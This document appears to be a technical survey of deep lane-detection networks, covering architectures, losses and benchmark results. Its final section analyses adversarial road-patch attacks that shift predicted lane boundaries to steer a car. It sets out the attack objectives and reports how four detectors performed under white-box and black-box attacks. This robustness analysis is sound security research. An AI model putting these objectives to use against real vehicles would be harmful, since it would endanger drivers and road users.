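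With the same ResNet-34 encoder, F1 on CULane was 65.1 without message passing, 72.7 with SCNN's message passing and 74.5 with RESA. The RESA score also reflects a new decoder, which enlarges the score maps in several learned stages instead of one interpolation. The decoder raised F1 by 3.5 points on its own but by only 0.2 once RESA's message passing was in place.

### The costs of scoring every pixel

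A segmentation-based detector outputs far more values than are needed to describe the lanes. For one CULane image, SCNN computes 5 × 800 × 288 = 1,152,000 scores, most of them for sky, cars and bare road. Its decoder then takes one position per lane boundary from every 20th row, so even four full-height boundaries need only about 60 positions. PolyLaneNet, a curve-fitting detector, describes five boundaries with 31 numbers. *LanePerf* (2025), a method for estimating how well lane detectors perform on unlabelled roads, notes that curve-fitting detectors predict far fewer values and are generally faster. *GFSR* (2026), a lane detection paper, also says that LaneNet and SCNN have substantial computational overhead.

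Slowness is a fair objection to SCNN, but less so to segmentation-based detectors as a whole. OpenPilot 0.7.0 processes 20 frames a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per frame. LaneNet, ENet-SAD and the larger version of RESA all took less than 30 milliseconds per frame, although they ran on desktop graphics cards rather than a car's computer.

A more basic weakness is that training does not include the decoding step. Suppose that in one image row SCNN's score for a boundary is 0.40 on the real paint and 0.38 on a tar seam 100 pixels away, with the rest of the probability at the seam assigned to the background. If the seam's score rises to 0.42, the loss, which is summed over 230,400 pixels, grows by about 0.03, but the decoded point jumps by 100 pixels. Hou and colleagues average the score maps over 9 × 9 pixels before looking for peaks, which suppresses isolated high scores but would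 not remove a long seam.

The next step, curve fitting, can pass such an error on in full. SCNN's splines run through every peak, including a wrong one, whereas LaneNet fits a polynomial to all the pixels in a group, so a few stray ones move it less. Neven and colleagues included curve fitting when they trained H-Net, but they used annotated points, so the network that labels the pixels is not corrected when the final curve is wrong.

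The segmentation loss does not require a lane boundary to be smooth, because it sums a penalty for each pixel and has no term that compares neighbouring pixels. A line with a sideways jump can receive the same loss as an unbroken line that is slightly too thin. Message passing helps the network learn continuity from the annotations, but the network can still output a broken line. *GFSR* similarly criticises these detectors for favouring local cues and representing the overall layout of the lanes poorly.

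A detector that scores pixels can also follow any shape the road takes, which is useful on bends. On CULane's images of curves, SCNN reached an F1 score of 64.4 and the larger version of RESA reached 70.3. BézierLaneNet, which can only draw cubic curves, scored 62.45.

### Early scores and current work

The four detectors had the following results when they were new. The times come from different graphics cards and image sizes, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

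| Detector | Year | TuSimple accuracy | CULane F1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 2017 | 96.53% | 71.6 | 133.5 ms |
| LaneNet | 2018 | 96.4% | – | 19 ms |
| ENet-SAD | 2019 | 96.64% | 70.8 | 13.4 ms |
| RESA, ResNet-34 | 2020 | 96.82% | 74.5 | 22 ms |
| RESA, ResNet-50 | 2020 | – | 75.3 | 28 ms |

Zheng and colleagues list a network called LaneNet with only 93.38% on TuSimple. They cite a different LaneNet from the one by Neven and colleagues, but give the false-positive rate that Neven and colleagues published, so they probably mixed up the two.

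The scores in the TuSimple column give little indication of which design is better, because they all lie within 0.6 points of the 96.22% that perfectly fitted straight lines would achieve. The CULane scores differ more between detectors and also show which conditions the detectors handled poorly. The larger RESA scored 92.1 on normal images, 69.9 at night and 47.7 where no line was visible.

Detectors from other families have since exceeded these scores. GANet, the keypoint-based detector by Wang and colleagues, reached 79.63 on CULane in 2022, and *LanePerf* uses the anchor-based CLRNet as its test model because of its strong performance and the growing attention it receives. Some methods do without score maps. *Automatically Generating High-Precision Simulated Road Networking in Traffic Scenario* (2025) describes segmenting, aggregating and fitting curves as the conventional procedure,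 and replaces it with a network that predicts the parameters of the lane shape directly.

Work on segmentation-based detectors nevertheless continued into 2026. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) added a new attention module to six of them, and each improved more than it did with self-attention distillation. *Efficient Sequential Neural Network with Spatial-Temporal Attention and Linear LSTM* (2026) uses several consecutive frames to classify pixels as lane or background, whereas SCNN and LaneNet have no memory of earlier frames. Its scores count correctly classified pixels, so they don't measure the accuracy of a curve drawn from those pixels.

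*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) still tests segmentation-based detectors as one of five families. Much of the recent work improves or extends established designs, and *GFSR* (2026) gives LaneNet, SCNN and RESA as examples of the family.

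## Anchor-based lane detectors

In anchor-based lane detection, "anchor" has two meanings. A line anchor is a straight line across the image, and the network predicts how far a lane boundary deviates from it. A row anchor is an image row, and the network predicts the column where a boundary crosses it.

Yu and colleagues use this division, but other papers don't. Tabelini reserves "anchor" for lines and calls the other approach row-wise classification. *CLRerNet* (2023) calls CLRNet "row-based" even though it uses line anchors, presumably because CLRNet also returns one column per row.

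### Line anchors in Line-CNN and LaneATT

Line-CNN, from 2019, was the first lane detector with line anchors. It adapted them from object detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which spread boxes of standard shapes over the image and predict how to adjust a nearby box to fit an object. Instead of boxes, Line-CNN uses rays that start at the left, bottom and right edges of the image and run at various angles. The network predicts the horizontal distance between each ray and a nearby lane boundary, using only the image features at the point where the ray starts.

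LaneATT, which Tabelini published with its code, uses the same rays but collects features along their whole length. An anchor has an origin (x_orig, y_orig) on one of the three edges and an angle θ. The encoder, which lane detection papers usually call the backbone, turns the 640 × 360 image into a coarse feature map whose cells each cover δ × δ pixels. In row y_j of that map, the anchor passes through column

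x_j = ⌊ (y_j − y_orig/δ) / tan θ + x_orig/δ ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that δ is 32 and that an anchor leaves the bottom edge at pixel column 160, at an angle of 60°. Counting rows upwards from the bottom, it passes through cells 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and so on. The network joins the feature values of all these cells into one long list, with zeros for rows in which the anchor lies outside the image.

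This pooling along the line matters more than any other part of LaneATT that Tabelini tested. When LaneATT used features from a single point, as Line-CNN does, its F1 on CULane fell from 76.68 to 64.89. In a small encoder, each cell draws on only a limited area around it, so a cell at the edge of the image contains little information about the far end of the boundary.

Features along an anchor are of little use if a lorry covers the boundary there. LaneATT therefore lets every anchor draw on the others. From the local features a_i of anchor i, a layer computes a weight w_ij for every other anchor j. The weights sum to 1, and the network adds up the other anchors' features accordingly:

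g_i = Σ_{j≠i} w_ij a_j.

If the layer gives a weight of 0.8 to an anchor on the visible right boundary and 0.2 to one on the next boundary over, g_i is 0.8 a_right + 0.2 a_next. The network uses a_i and g_i to predict whether a boundary exists near anchor i and where it runs. Removing this attention mechanism lowered F1 to 75.78 and raised the speed from 171 to 196 frames a second. Through the mechanism, a false mark near one anchor can also affect the boundaries predicted from others, though these tests on clean images don't show how strong that effect is.

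For each anchor the network outputs 75 numbers:

- two probabilities, for lane boundary and background, the first of which is the existence score
- 72 horizontal offsets, one for every fifth pixel row or so
- a length, which says how many of those rows the boundary occupies, counted from the anchor's origin

The predicted column in each row is the anchor's column plus the offset. If the anchor crosses a row at column 300 and the offset is −12, the boundary is at column 288. Because each row has its own offset, a straight anchor can produce a curved boundary, or even one with a sudden kink, which a cubic curve cannot represent.

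### Training LaneATT and removing duplicates

Training needs a rule for which anchors belong to which annotated boundary. LaneATT measures the average horizontal distance between two lines over the n rows they share:

D(a, b) = (1/n) Σ_i |x_i^a − x_i^b|.

An anchor counts as a match if its distance D from an annotated boundary is below 15 pixels, and as background if D is above 20 pixels. Anchors in between are not used in training.

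Background anchors greatly outnumber matched ones, so the existence score is trained with the focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty −log p by (1 − p)^γ. Here p is the probability given to the correct answer, and γ is commonly set to 2. Suppose 990 background anchors are easy, with p = 0.99 each, and one anchor on a real boundary has p = 0.1. The easy anchors contribute 9.9 in total under the usual penalty and the hard one contributes 2.3, so the easy ones dominate. The focal loss reduces these contributions to 0.001 and 1.9. Tabelini et al. found that replacing the focal loss with the usual penalty lowered F1 from 76.68 to 75.54.

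The offsets and the length use the smooth-L1 loss, which applies only to matched anchors. For an error d it is

d²/2 if |d| < 1, and |d| − 1/2 otherwise.

An error of 20 pixels costs 19.5, whereas a squared error would cost 400, so a few badly wrong rows don't dominate training.

Several neighbouring anchors usually find the same boundary. To remove the duplicates, the software keeps the prediction with the highest existence score, deletes all others whose distance D from it is below a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining predictions. This step is called non-maximum suppression, and Tabelini identifies it as one of the main limits on LaneATT's speed.

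LaneATT uses only 1,000 of the full set of 2,782 anchors, both in training and at inference, choosing those that most often match a boundary in the training images. In one series of tests on CULane, F1 was 68.68 with 250 anchors, 76.66 with 1,000 and 75.91 with 1,250, so adding anchors does not always raise F1. The selection favours common road layouts, and a boundary in a rare position may have no anchor close to it.

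### Coarse-to-fine refinement in CLRNet

At close range, other road markings can look exactly like lane boundaries. Zheng shows a detector mistaking a long white marking for a boundary when it uses only shallow features, which are detailed but cover a small area. Deep features take in more of the scene but place boundaries less accurately. CLRNet first uses deep features to locate boundaries roughly, then uses shallower ones to correct their positions.

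Its anchors are not fixed in advance. Their starting points and angles are weights, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. Each image then goes through three rounds of refinement,

P_t = P_{t−1} ∘ R_t(L_{t−1}, P_{t−1}), for t = 1, 2, 3,

where P is the starting point and angle of an anchor, L₀ to L₂ are feature maps from coarse to fine, and R_t is the set of layers that computes the correction. In each round the network samples 36 points along the anchor's current position, collects their features and moves the anchor. The next round samples along the new position, which is normally closer to the real boundary. CLRNet also compares the features along each anchor with a small summary of the whole feature map, which helps when the boundary itself is invisible.

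The order of the rounds mainly affects how precisely lanes are located. With a single round on the coarsest features, the ResNet-18 version reached an F1 of 78.27 at CULane's usual overlap threshold of 0.5 and 16.54 at a threshold of 0.9. Three rounds from coarse to fine raised these scores to 78.91 and 20.09, while three rounds from fine to coarse gave 78.73 and 17.58. At a threshold of 0.9, a line parallel to the annotation must lie within 1.6 pixels of it.

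### The line-overlap loss

The smooth-L1 loss treats the rows of a boundary as separate problems, whereas CULane scores the boundary as a whole. Zheng's line-overlap loss brings training closer to the benchmark. It widens each predicted point x_p and each annotated point x_g by e = 15 pixels to both sides, which gives two intervals per row, and computes

O_i = min(x_p + e, x_g + e) − max(x_p − e, x_g − e)

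U_i = max(x_p + e, x_g + e) − min(x_p − e, x_g − e)

LineIoU = Σ O_i / Σ U_i, loss = 1 − LineIoU.

Suppose the annotated boundary is at column 400 and the predicted one at 410. The intervals run from 385 to 415 and from 395 to 425. They share 20 pixels and together cover 40, so the score is 0.5. If the shift is the same in all rows, the whole boundary also scores 0.5.

If the two intervals don't touch, O_i becomes negative. A shift of 60 pixels gives −30/90, or −0.33, and a shift of 100 gives −70/130, or −0.54. An ordinary overlap score would be 0 in both cases, so it couldn't guide training on which way to move the line. *[Re] CLRNet* (2023), a reproduction study, says that a score of −1 means no overlap, but under the formula the score is already 0 when the intervals just touch, and it approaches −1 as they move very far apart.

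Because the formula adds up all rows before dividing, a few very wrong rows can sharply lower the score. A predicted boundary that is exact in 35 rows and off in the last five is accepted under TuSimple accuracy, however large the error. Its line-overlap score is 0.84 if those five rows are off by 21 pixels, 0.41 if they are off by 100 and −0.25 if they are off by 400.

The loss does not exactly match the benchmark, because CULane measures a line's width at right angles to the line, whereas the loss measures it horizontally. For a boundary that slants at 45 degrees and a horizontal shift of 10 pixels, the benchmark gives an IoU of about 0.62, while the loss gives 0.5.

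The loss improves lane localization more than detection. When Zheng added it to a basic version of CLRNet, F1 at the 0.5 threshold fell from 78.37 to 78.27, while F1 at 0.9 rose from 14.43 to 16.54. In the complete detector, it raised mF1, the average F1 over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, by about one point compared with the best-tuned smooth-L1 loss.

### Row anchors and Ultra Fast Lane Detection

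With row anchors, the detector needs no reference lines. Qin, Wang and Li (2020), in *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection*, divide each of a series of image rows into cells. For every boundary and every row, their network selects either the one cell that contains the boundary or an extra option for "no lane". On CULane there are four boundaries, 28 rows and 150 cells, so the network computes

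4 × 28 × (150 + 1) = 16,912 numbers.

SCNN computes 68 times as many output values as Ultra Fast Lane Detection for an image of the same size. The gain in speed is smaller because the encoder still has to process the whole image. With a ResNet-34 encoder, Ultra Fast Lane Detection took 5.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 50.5 milliseconds for a segmentation network with the same encoder.

A cell on CULane is about 11 pixels wide in the original frame, which would make the boundary look like a staircase. The detector avoids this by computing the position as an average of the cell numbers k, weighted by their probabilities:

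position = Σ_k k · p_k.

If a row has five cells with probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the position is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2, slightly to the right of the middle of cell 3. Choosing the most likely cell would give 3. The average excludes the "no lane" option. On TuSimple, the weighted average raised accuracy only from 95.77% to 95.87%, which is unsurprising given the benchmark's 20-pixel tolerance.

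When two marks have similar probabilities, averaging can place the boundary between them, where there is no mark. Suppose the real paint is in cell 50 with a probability of 0.52, and a tar seam is in cell 60 with a probability of 0.48. The computed position is 54.8. As the seam's probability grows, the weighted average slides towards the seam, whereas SCNN's decoded point would jump from one mark to the other. Small changes in the scores therefore move the average only slightly, but the boundary is already wrong while the paint still has the higher probability.

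Qin and colleagues also build the usual shape of lanes into training. One extra loss penalizes differences between the cell probabilities of neighbouring rows. Another penalizes bends, by comparing the sideways step between two rows with the next step:

|(x_j − x_{j+1}) − (x_{j+1} − x_{j+2})|.

For the positions 50, 52 and 54 it is 0, and for 50, 52 and 57 it is 3. The justification is that most lanes are straight, and even a curved lane looks mostly straight in the image because of perspective. Together the two losses raised TuSimple accuracy from 95.64% to 95.96%.

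### Speed and hidden boundaries

Anchors build in the fact that lane boundaries are long, thin and roughly straight, so the network doesn't have to learn this from scratch. LaneATT with 1,000 anchors outputs 75,000 numbers per image, many more than Ultra Fast Lane Detection but only about a fifteenth as many as SCNN. Using ResNet-18 encoders and the same GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, Zheng measured 282 frames a second for Ultra Fast Lane Detection and 153 for LaneATT.

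Assuming that a boundary is one continuous line should also help when cars or glare hide part of it. CULane can test this because it includes crowded images and images without a visible line. With ResNet-34 encoders, the segmentation-based RESA scored 72.4 on the crowded images and 46.3 on those without a visible line. The anchor-based LaneATT scored 75.0 and 49.4, and CLRNet, also anchor-based, scored 78.1 and 54.0. The detectors also differ in their training, so anchors may not account for the whole gap.

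Qin and colleagues make a similar claim for row anchors. Each row's decision uses features from the entire image, so the network can locate a hidden boundary from the other boundaries, the shape of the road or even the direction of the cars. The evidence is mixed. With ResNet-34, Ultra Fast Lane Detection scored 70.2 on crowded images and 44.4 on images without a visible line. A plain segmentation network with ResNet-50 scored much lower, at 64.1 and 38.1, but RESA scored higher on both.

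A network that uses the whole image can also easily memorize typical road layouts. Qin and colleagues found that their network easily overfitted the training images, so they rotated and shifted them to add variety. The published model still predicts many boundaries that don't exist. When Tabelini ran its code on TuSimple, 19% of its predicted boundaries were false, compared with less than 4% for LaneATT with the same encoders. Its accuracy of about 95.8% doesn't reflect these errors because the metric doesn't penalize extra boundaries.

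### Starting points away from the image edge

Line-CNN and LaneATT assume that every boundary enters the image at the left, bottom or right edge. This holds on CULane, but the car's own bonnet or a vehicle in the next lane can cover the lower part of a boundary, so its visible part starts away from the edge. In *ADNet*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on VIL-100, a dataset of 10,000 video frames in varying resolutions. CLRNet with a ResNet-101 encoder scored 59.41 on VIL-100, compared with 80.13 on CULane.

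ADNet predicts where anchors start instead of using fixed starting points. It produces one map of the probability that a boundary starts at each location, and a second map of the angle at which a boundary would leave that location. It then starts an anchor at each likely starting point. With ResNet-101, ADNet scored 90.90 on VIL-100.

Xiao and colleagues also ran a version of ADNet whose anchors had to start at the image edges. With ResNet-18, its F1 was 65.05, against 89.97 for the unrestricted version, but accuracy was nearly identical (94.25% and 94.23%). The restricted version therefore seems to position lanes correctly from side to side and to lose F1 mainly because it extends them to the image edge, through rows where no lane is annotated. This would hardly affect a steering controller, provided the extension lines up with the real boundary. The gap between CLRNet and ADNet is more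 serious, because CLRNet's accuracy was also lower, at 88.65% against 94.27%.

The same paper adds a penalty to the line-overlap loss for lines that lie far apart. For lines 90 pixels apart, the penalty lowers the score from −0.5 to −1. The change raised F1 on VIL-100 by 5.2 points for a small version of ADNet, but by only 0.2 for a larger version. The gains on CULane were similarly small.

Other detectors also fit their anchors to the image. *Structure Guided Lane Detection* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2021) generates anchors from the vanishing point, where parallel lanes seem to meet. Yu and colleagues object that fixed anchors are the same for every image and that only a few of the 2,782 are useful at any moment. They instead predict one anchor for each railway track in the image, which makes removing duplicates unnecessary.

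### Forks, bends and nearly horizontal boundaries

At a fork, two boundaries share their lower part and separate further up. Suppose they coincide in the lower 50 of 72 rows and then separate steadily, reaching 60 pixels apart at the top. Their average distance D is only about 9 pixels. If the threshold for duplicates is higher, LaneATT deletes one branch. A row-anchor detector avoids this problem if it gives each branch a separate output, but Ultra Fast Lane Detection has only four outputs on CULane. CondLaneNet, a row-anchor detector from 2021, first locates the start of each boundary and then selects its cells row by row. According to *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization*, CondLaneNet has a separate recurrent module for forks and closely spaced lines.

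*PoseDriver* (Borhani, Mordan and colleagues, 2026) states that predefined anchors struggle with Y-shaped lanes. Its table for OpenLane, a dataset of 200,000 images with many difficult road layouts, only partly supports this claim. The medium-sized LaneATT has an F1 of 31.0 overall and 26.5 where lanes merge or split, while the medium-sized CondLaneNet has 55.0 and 47.8. Both drop by about the same proportion, so LaneATT is weaker in general rather than at forks in particular. LaneATT does have particular trouble at intersections, where it scores 17.0 and CondLaneNet scores 50.7.

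Sharp curves are difficult for LaneATT because its anchors are straight. On CULane's curve images, it scored 63.8 with ResNet-18, 67.7 with ResNet-34 and 64.1 with ResNet-122, so a bigger encoder does not solve the problem. Ultra Fast Lane Detection depends much more on its encoder, scoring 57.9 with ResNet-18 and 69.5 with ResNet-34. CLRNet, which can turn and move its anchors before it predicts offsets, scored 72.8 with ResNet-34.

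Line anchors and row anchors both describe a boundary by a single column per row, so they cannot represent a boundary that runs horizontally across the image or turns back down. They are also less accurate on nearly horizontal boundaries, such as those of a lane far to the side. If a boundary rises at 10 degrees, an error of 3 pixels in height becomes an error of 17 pixels in its column. Qin, Zhang and Li (2022), in *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification*, therefore add column anchors, on which the network predicts the row instead. This second version of their detector reached an F1 of 76.0 on CULane with ResNet-34, up from 72.3 for the first.

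An experiment with keypoints suggests that fixed rows reduce accuracy somewhat. Borhani and colleagues trained their detector on 24 points per boundary, and it scored 76.93 on CULane when the points were taken at fixed vertical intervals, compared with 78.50 when they were spaced evenly along the boundary.

### The families on CULane in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons between families are fairest when the detectors use the same encoder, so all those in the following table use ResNet-34. The scores come from Zheng and from Xiao and colleagues, who also measured the speeds, each on a single graphics card. AtrousFormer is the best segmentation-based detector that Xiao and colleagues list.

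| Detector | Family | CULane F1 | F1 on curves | Frames/s, GTX 1080 Ti (Zheng) | Frames/s, RTX 3090 (Xiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra Fast Lane Detection | row anchors | 72.3 | 69.5 | 170 | – |
| RESA | segmentation | 74.5 | 68.6 | 45.5 | – |
| BézierLaneNet | curve fitting | 75.6 | 62.5 | – | 78 |
| Ultra Fast, second version | row anchors | 76.0 | 70.1 | – | 114 |
| LaneATT | line anchors | 76.7 | 67.7 | 129 | – |
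| AtrousFormer | segmentation | 78.1 | 71.1 | – | – |
| CondLaneNet | row anchors | 78.7 | 73.9 | 128 | 70 |
| ADNet | line anchors | 78.9 | 70.6 | – | 77 |
| GANet | keypoints | 79.4 | 76.3 | – | 69 |
| CLRNet | line anchors | 79.7 | 72.8 | 103 | 63 |

CLRNet leads overall, but GANet is 0.3 points behind and better on curves. Scores vary more within a family than between the best detectors of different families. Row-anchor detectors, for example, range from 72.3 to 78.7.

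The speeds are only comparable within one column. CLRNet and CondLaneNet appear to be much slower on the RTX 3090, although it is the newer and more powerful card, so the two papers must have measured speed differently. RESA's 45.5 frames a second matches the 22 milliseconds per image reported in its own paper, which suggests that Zheng copied the figure. Software also affects speed. With TensorRT, a program that optimizes networks for Nvidia hardware, CLRNet's speed rose from 103 to 156 frames a second on the same card.

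Newer results don't change the order much. In the table in *PoseDriver* from 2026, CLRerNet ranks first with 81.43, three years after its publication. CLRerNet keeps CLRNet's refinement but replaces the line-overlap loss with one based on a different overlap measure, LaneIoU. The table also lists the keypoint-based RCLane at 80.50, CLRNet at 80.47 and the keypoint-based detector by Borhani and colleagues at 80.01. It doesn't include speeds and has at least one error, since it lists the largest LaneATT at 77.72, while Tabelini reported 77.02. Other detectors from 2025 or 2026 may score higher.

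The two line-anchor results at the top come from versions that use a different encoder, DLA-34. Changing from ResNet-34 to DLA-34 raised CLRNet's score by 0.7 points, more than the gap between CLRNet and the best keypoint-based detectors.

A detector with a higher F1 can also report more false boundaries. CULane's crossroad images contain no annotated lanes, so every boundary a detector reports there is an error. CLRerNet reported 1,540 such boundaries, CLRNet 1,155 and RCLane 931.

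Recent work has also tried to reduce CLRNet's computation. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *CLRKDNet*, remove the repeated refinement and train the smaller network to copy a full CLRNet. They report accuracy close to the original, but describe the gain both as up to 60% less time per image and as up to 60% more speed. These claims differ, because 60% less time would make the detector two and a half times as fast.

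Among the leading detectors on OpenLane, encoder size mattered more than detector family. The detector by Borhani and colleagues scored 63.6 with about 30 million weights, nearly the same as the best earlier detector in their table, which scored 63.4. With a larger encoder, which brought the total to about 220 million weights, it scored 71.5.

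## How altered images move the predicted lane boundaries

An optimization attack needs an objective, a number that the attacker tries to raise or lower by changing the image. The choice is easy for a classifier, where the attacker can lower the probability of the correct class or raise that of a chosen wrong one. Attacks on object detectors do much the same with the score of a box. In a lane detector, only the existence scores can be used this way, and lowering them removes boundaries without sending the car in any particular direction.

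Raising the training loss is a poor way to steer a car, because the loss grows with any error, including opposite errors in the two boundaries that leave the midline where it was. An attack that steers the car has to shift the boundaries in the same direction.

The obvious objective is the steering angle itself. As Sato and colleagues note, earlier attacks used it against networks that turn an image directly into a steering angle. In a system that first detects lanes, the attacker would need an unbroken chain of slopes from the image to the wheels:

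∂(steering)/∂(image) = ∂(steering)/∂(path) × ∂(path)/∂(lanes) × ∂(lanes)/∂(image).

The first factor is the difficult one because model predictive control finds the steering angle by searching among possible steering sequences, so no simple formula connects the angle to the path. Steering limits add another problem. If the controller already asks for 5° and the actuator allows only 1.25° in that frame, changing the path so that the controller asks for 6° turns the wheels no further, and the slope is zero. Sato and colleagues therefore describe the controller as generally not differentiable. However, Sato and Chen mention that differentiable controllers exist. They suggest using one to train better lane detectors, but it would also let an attacker calculate the first factor.

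Both studies instead chose objectives that depend only on the predicted lanes.

### Bending the desired path

Sato and colleagues try to change the slope of the desired path. The controller follows that path, so a path that bends to the left should make the car turn left. Leaving aside a term that penalizes conspicuous changes to the image, their objective is

f = Σ_t Σ_d ρ_t′(d),

where ρ_t(d) is the sideways position of the path at distance d in frame t, and ρ_t′(d) is its slope there. The attack raises f to send the car one way and lowers it to send the car the other way. It has to cover many frames because one bad frame barely moves the car.

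OpenPilot 0.7.0 predicts points and fits curves to them, so the fitting step must be differentiable as well. A least-squares fit meets this condition:

ξ = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀP.

P contains the predicted sideways positions, V the powers of their distances (1, d, d², d³), and ξ the coefficients of the curve. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the predicted positions, with weights that depend only on the distances. Each of the path's coefficients is the average of the corresponding coefficients for the left and right boundaries.

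When a straight line is fitted to five predicted boundary points, at distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, the two end points affect its slope most. Moving the farthest point sideways by 10 centimetres changes the slope by 0.02, and moving the nearest point by the same amount in the same direction changes it by −0.02. Moving the middle point doesn't change it. An attacker can therefore change the slope most by pushing the two ends of the boundary in opposite directions.

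However, a controller responds to position as well as slope. If both boundaries shift half a metre to the left and stay parallel to the road, f does not change, but the car still steers half a metre to the left. Sato and colleagues therefore overstate the link when they call bending the path equivalent to changing the steering. This doesn't inflate their results, because the objective only guides the search, and they judge success by how far the simulated car moves.

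### Shifting the expected road centre

The path-bending objective was made for one system, which returns lanes in metres on the road. Sato and Chen wanted to attack four research detectors that return lanes in image coordinates, each in its own format. They chose the expected road centre, which is the average horizontal position of all predicted boundaries, weighted by confidence. If boundary l is at x_l, measured as a fraction of the image width, and has confidence π_l, a normalized version is

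c = Σ π_l x_l / Σ π_l.

The attack raises c to push the car to the right and lowers it to push the car to the left.

Take two boundaries at 0.35 and 0.65 of the image width, each with a confidence of 0.9. The expected centre is 0.50. Moving both boundaries to the right by 0.10 shifts it to 0.60. Leaving both in place and cutting the left one's confidence to 0.1 gives

c = (0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.65) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.62,

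which is a larger shift, although no point has moved.

If the altered image shifts the predicted boundaries to the right, the car's desired path moves right with them. If it instead lowers the left boundary's score below the usual threshold of 0.5, that boundary disappears from the output. When there is another lane on the left, the software may use that lane's far boundary instead, which moves the midline to the left, away from the attacker's intended direction.

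The slopes of c show how an optimizer can slide from one kind of change into the other:

∂c/∂x_l = π_l / Σπ

∂c/∂π_l = (x_l − c) / Σπ

At the start of the example, moving the left boundary by 0.01 raises c by 0.005, while cutting its confidence by 0.01 raises c by only about 0.0008. Once the confidence has dropped to 0.1, the same move raises c by 0.001 and the same cut raises it by 0.0027. As the confidence falls, cutting it further therefore has more effect on c, and moving the boundary has less. How easily an altered image can produce either change varies between detectors.

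Sato and Chen define the expected centre separately for each output format:

- For segmentation-based and row-anchor detectors, it is (1/(L·H)) Σ_l Σ_i Σ_j i · P_ij^l, where P_ij^l is the probability that boundary l passes through column i in row j, L is the number of boundaries and H the number of rows.
- For curve-fitting detectors, it is the average column of the detected curves over a set of sampled rows. Confidence does not appear in the formula.
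- For line-anchor detectors, the average column of each anchor, including its predicted offsets, is multiplied by the anchor's probability, and the results are added up.

None of these formulas divides by the total confidence, which can reverse the direction of the attack. With the two boundaries above, the line-anchor formula starts at 0.90, and cutting the left boundary's confidence lowers it to 0.62, so the same change now counts as a shift to the left. By this measure, an attack to the left could even succeed by erasing every boundary. Sato and Chen also give a centre in the middle of the image the value 0.5, which fits the normalized version, so their code may include a division that is missing from the paper.

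The objective also matches some detectors better than others. Ultra Fast Lane Detection computes each position as a weighted average that is nearly the objective itself, so a gain in the objective usually moves the predicted points too. SCNN's points move only when a new peak becomes the highest, so an attack can improve the objective for a while without moving them. With PolyLaneNet, small changes in confidence don't improve the objective, so the attack has to move the curves.

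### Four detectors on 60 attacked images

Sato and Chen tested one detector from each of four families on TuSimple: SCNN, Ultra Fast Lane Detection, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT. They picked 30 test clips at random and attacked each one once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 60 cases. The attacker had white-box access and could alter a limited area of the road surface in the recorded images. The test was open-loop, and they scored only the two boundaries of the ego lane in each clip's one annotated frame.

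A preprint of the same study, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021), adds two black-box attacks. One alters the same kind of road patch without using the network's gradients, and the other adds a single line to the road. The table gives TuSimple accuracy, which has a tolerance of 20 pixels.

| Detector | Family | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Black-box line |
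|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | segmentation | 89% | 58% | 86% | 72% |
| Ultra Fast | row anchors | 87% | 36% | 83% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | curve fitting | 72% | 53% | 65% | 68% |
| LaneATT | line anchors | 94% | 51% | 87% | 78% |

The white-box attack sharply lowered the F1 scores of all four detectors. F1 counts a boundary as correct only if more than 85% of its rows are right. It fell from 75% to 28% for SCNN, from 77% to 8% for Ultra Fast, from 50% to 19% for PolyLaneNet and from 88% to 29% for LaneATT.

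Which detector held up best depends on the measure. SCNN kept the highest accuracy, LaneATT kept the highest F1 by one point, and PolyLaneNet lost the least accuracy, 19 points, though it started from a lower accuracy. Ultra Fast came last on all three measures. With only 30 clips, the gap between PolyLaneNet's 53% and LaneATT's 51% means little.

Sato and Chen did not report a test with a harmless patch of the same size, which would show how much of the damage comes from changing the road surface alone. The black-box patch is a rough substitute, since it met the same limits on size and appearance but came from a weaker search. It lowered the detectors' scores by only 3 to 7 points, so most of the white-box damage seems to come from the optimization rather than the mere presence of a patch.

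These scores don't measure how far the boundaries moved or in which direction, but Sato and Chen's images show both. In one attack to the left, SCNN scored 79% although its boundaries bent heavily, while PolyLaneNet scored only 76% although its boundaries stayed roughly parallel to the real ones. Partly for this reason, Sato and Chen also ran closed-loop tests. Under attack, the car stayed closest to the lane centre with PolyLaneNet and strayed furthest with LaneATT.

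### Does the damage follow the detector family?

The experiment tested only one detector per family, so differences in the results could come from the family or from anything else that differs between the four detectors. Ultra Fast used a ResNet-18 encoder, while LaneATT used the larger ResNet-34. The detectors also had different training procedures and, as shown above, objectives that suited them to different degrees. A fair test would need several detectors from each family with the same encoder and training data.

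In a smaller experiment in the appendix of their 2022 paper, Sato and Chen trained the same four detectors further on 100 short clips from the Comma2k19 driving recordings and repeated the attacks on recorded drives. Ultra Fast's accuracy under attack fell from 0.60 to 0.49, which moved it from second place to last, while PolyLaneNet's rose from 0.59 to 0.62. In the closed-loop version, SCNN now deviated slightly less than PolyLaneNet, although Sato and Chen still call PolyLaneNet the most robust. The detectors' designs were the same, so the extra training must have changed the order.

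Sato and Chen's explanations for the differences are also inconclusive. In *WIP*, a workshop paper from April 2022, they suggest that Ultra Fast relies too much on local features, while SCNN may judge lanes by the wider scene. But in their main paper from the same year, they say that SCNN depends less on global information than the others. Qin and colleagues, who designed Ultra Fast, say that each of its decisions uses features from the whole image. These are all guesses about what information the networks use, and none of the three papers tests them under attack.

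LaneATT was especially easy to mislead with an added line in the closed-loop tests. Its anchors are straight lines, so a straight mark on the road may fit one of them unusually well. Sato and Chen also suggest that LaneATT may have overfitted to the bright, high-contrast images in TuSimple, since the driving recordings are duller. They add that LaneATT was the only line-anchor detector with public code at the time, so further research is needed to show whether other line-anchor detectors share the weakness.

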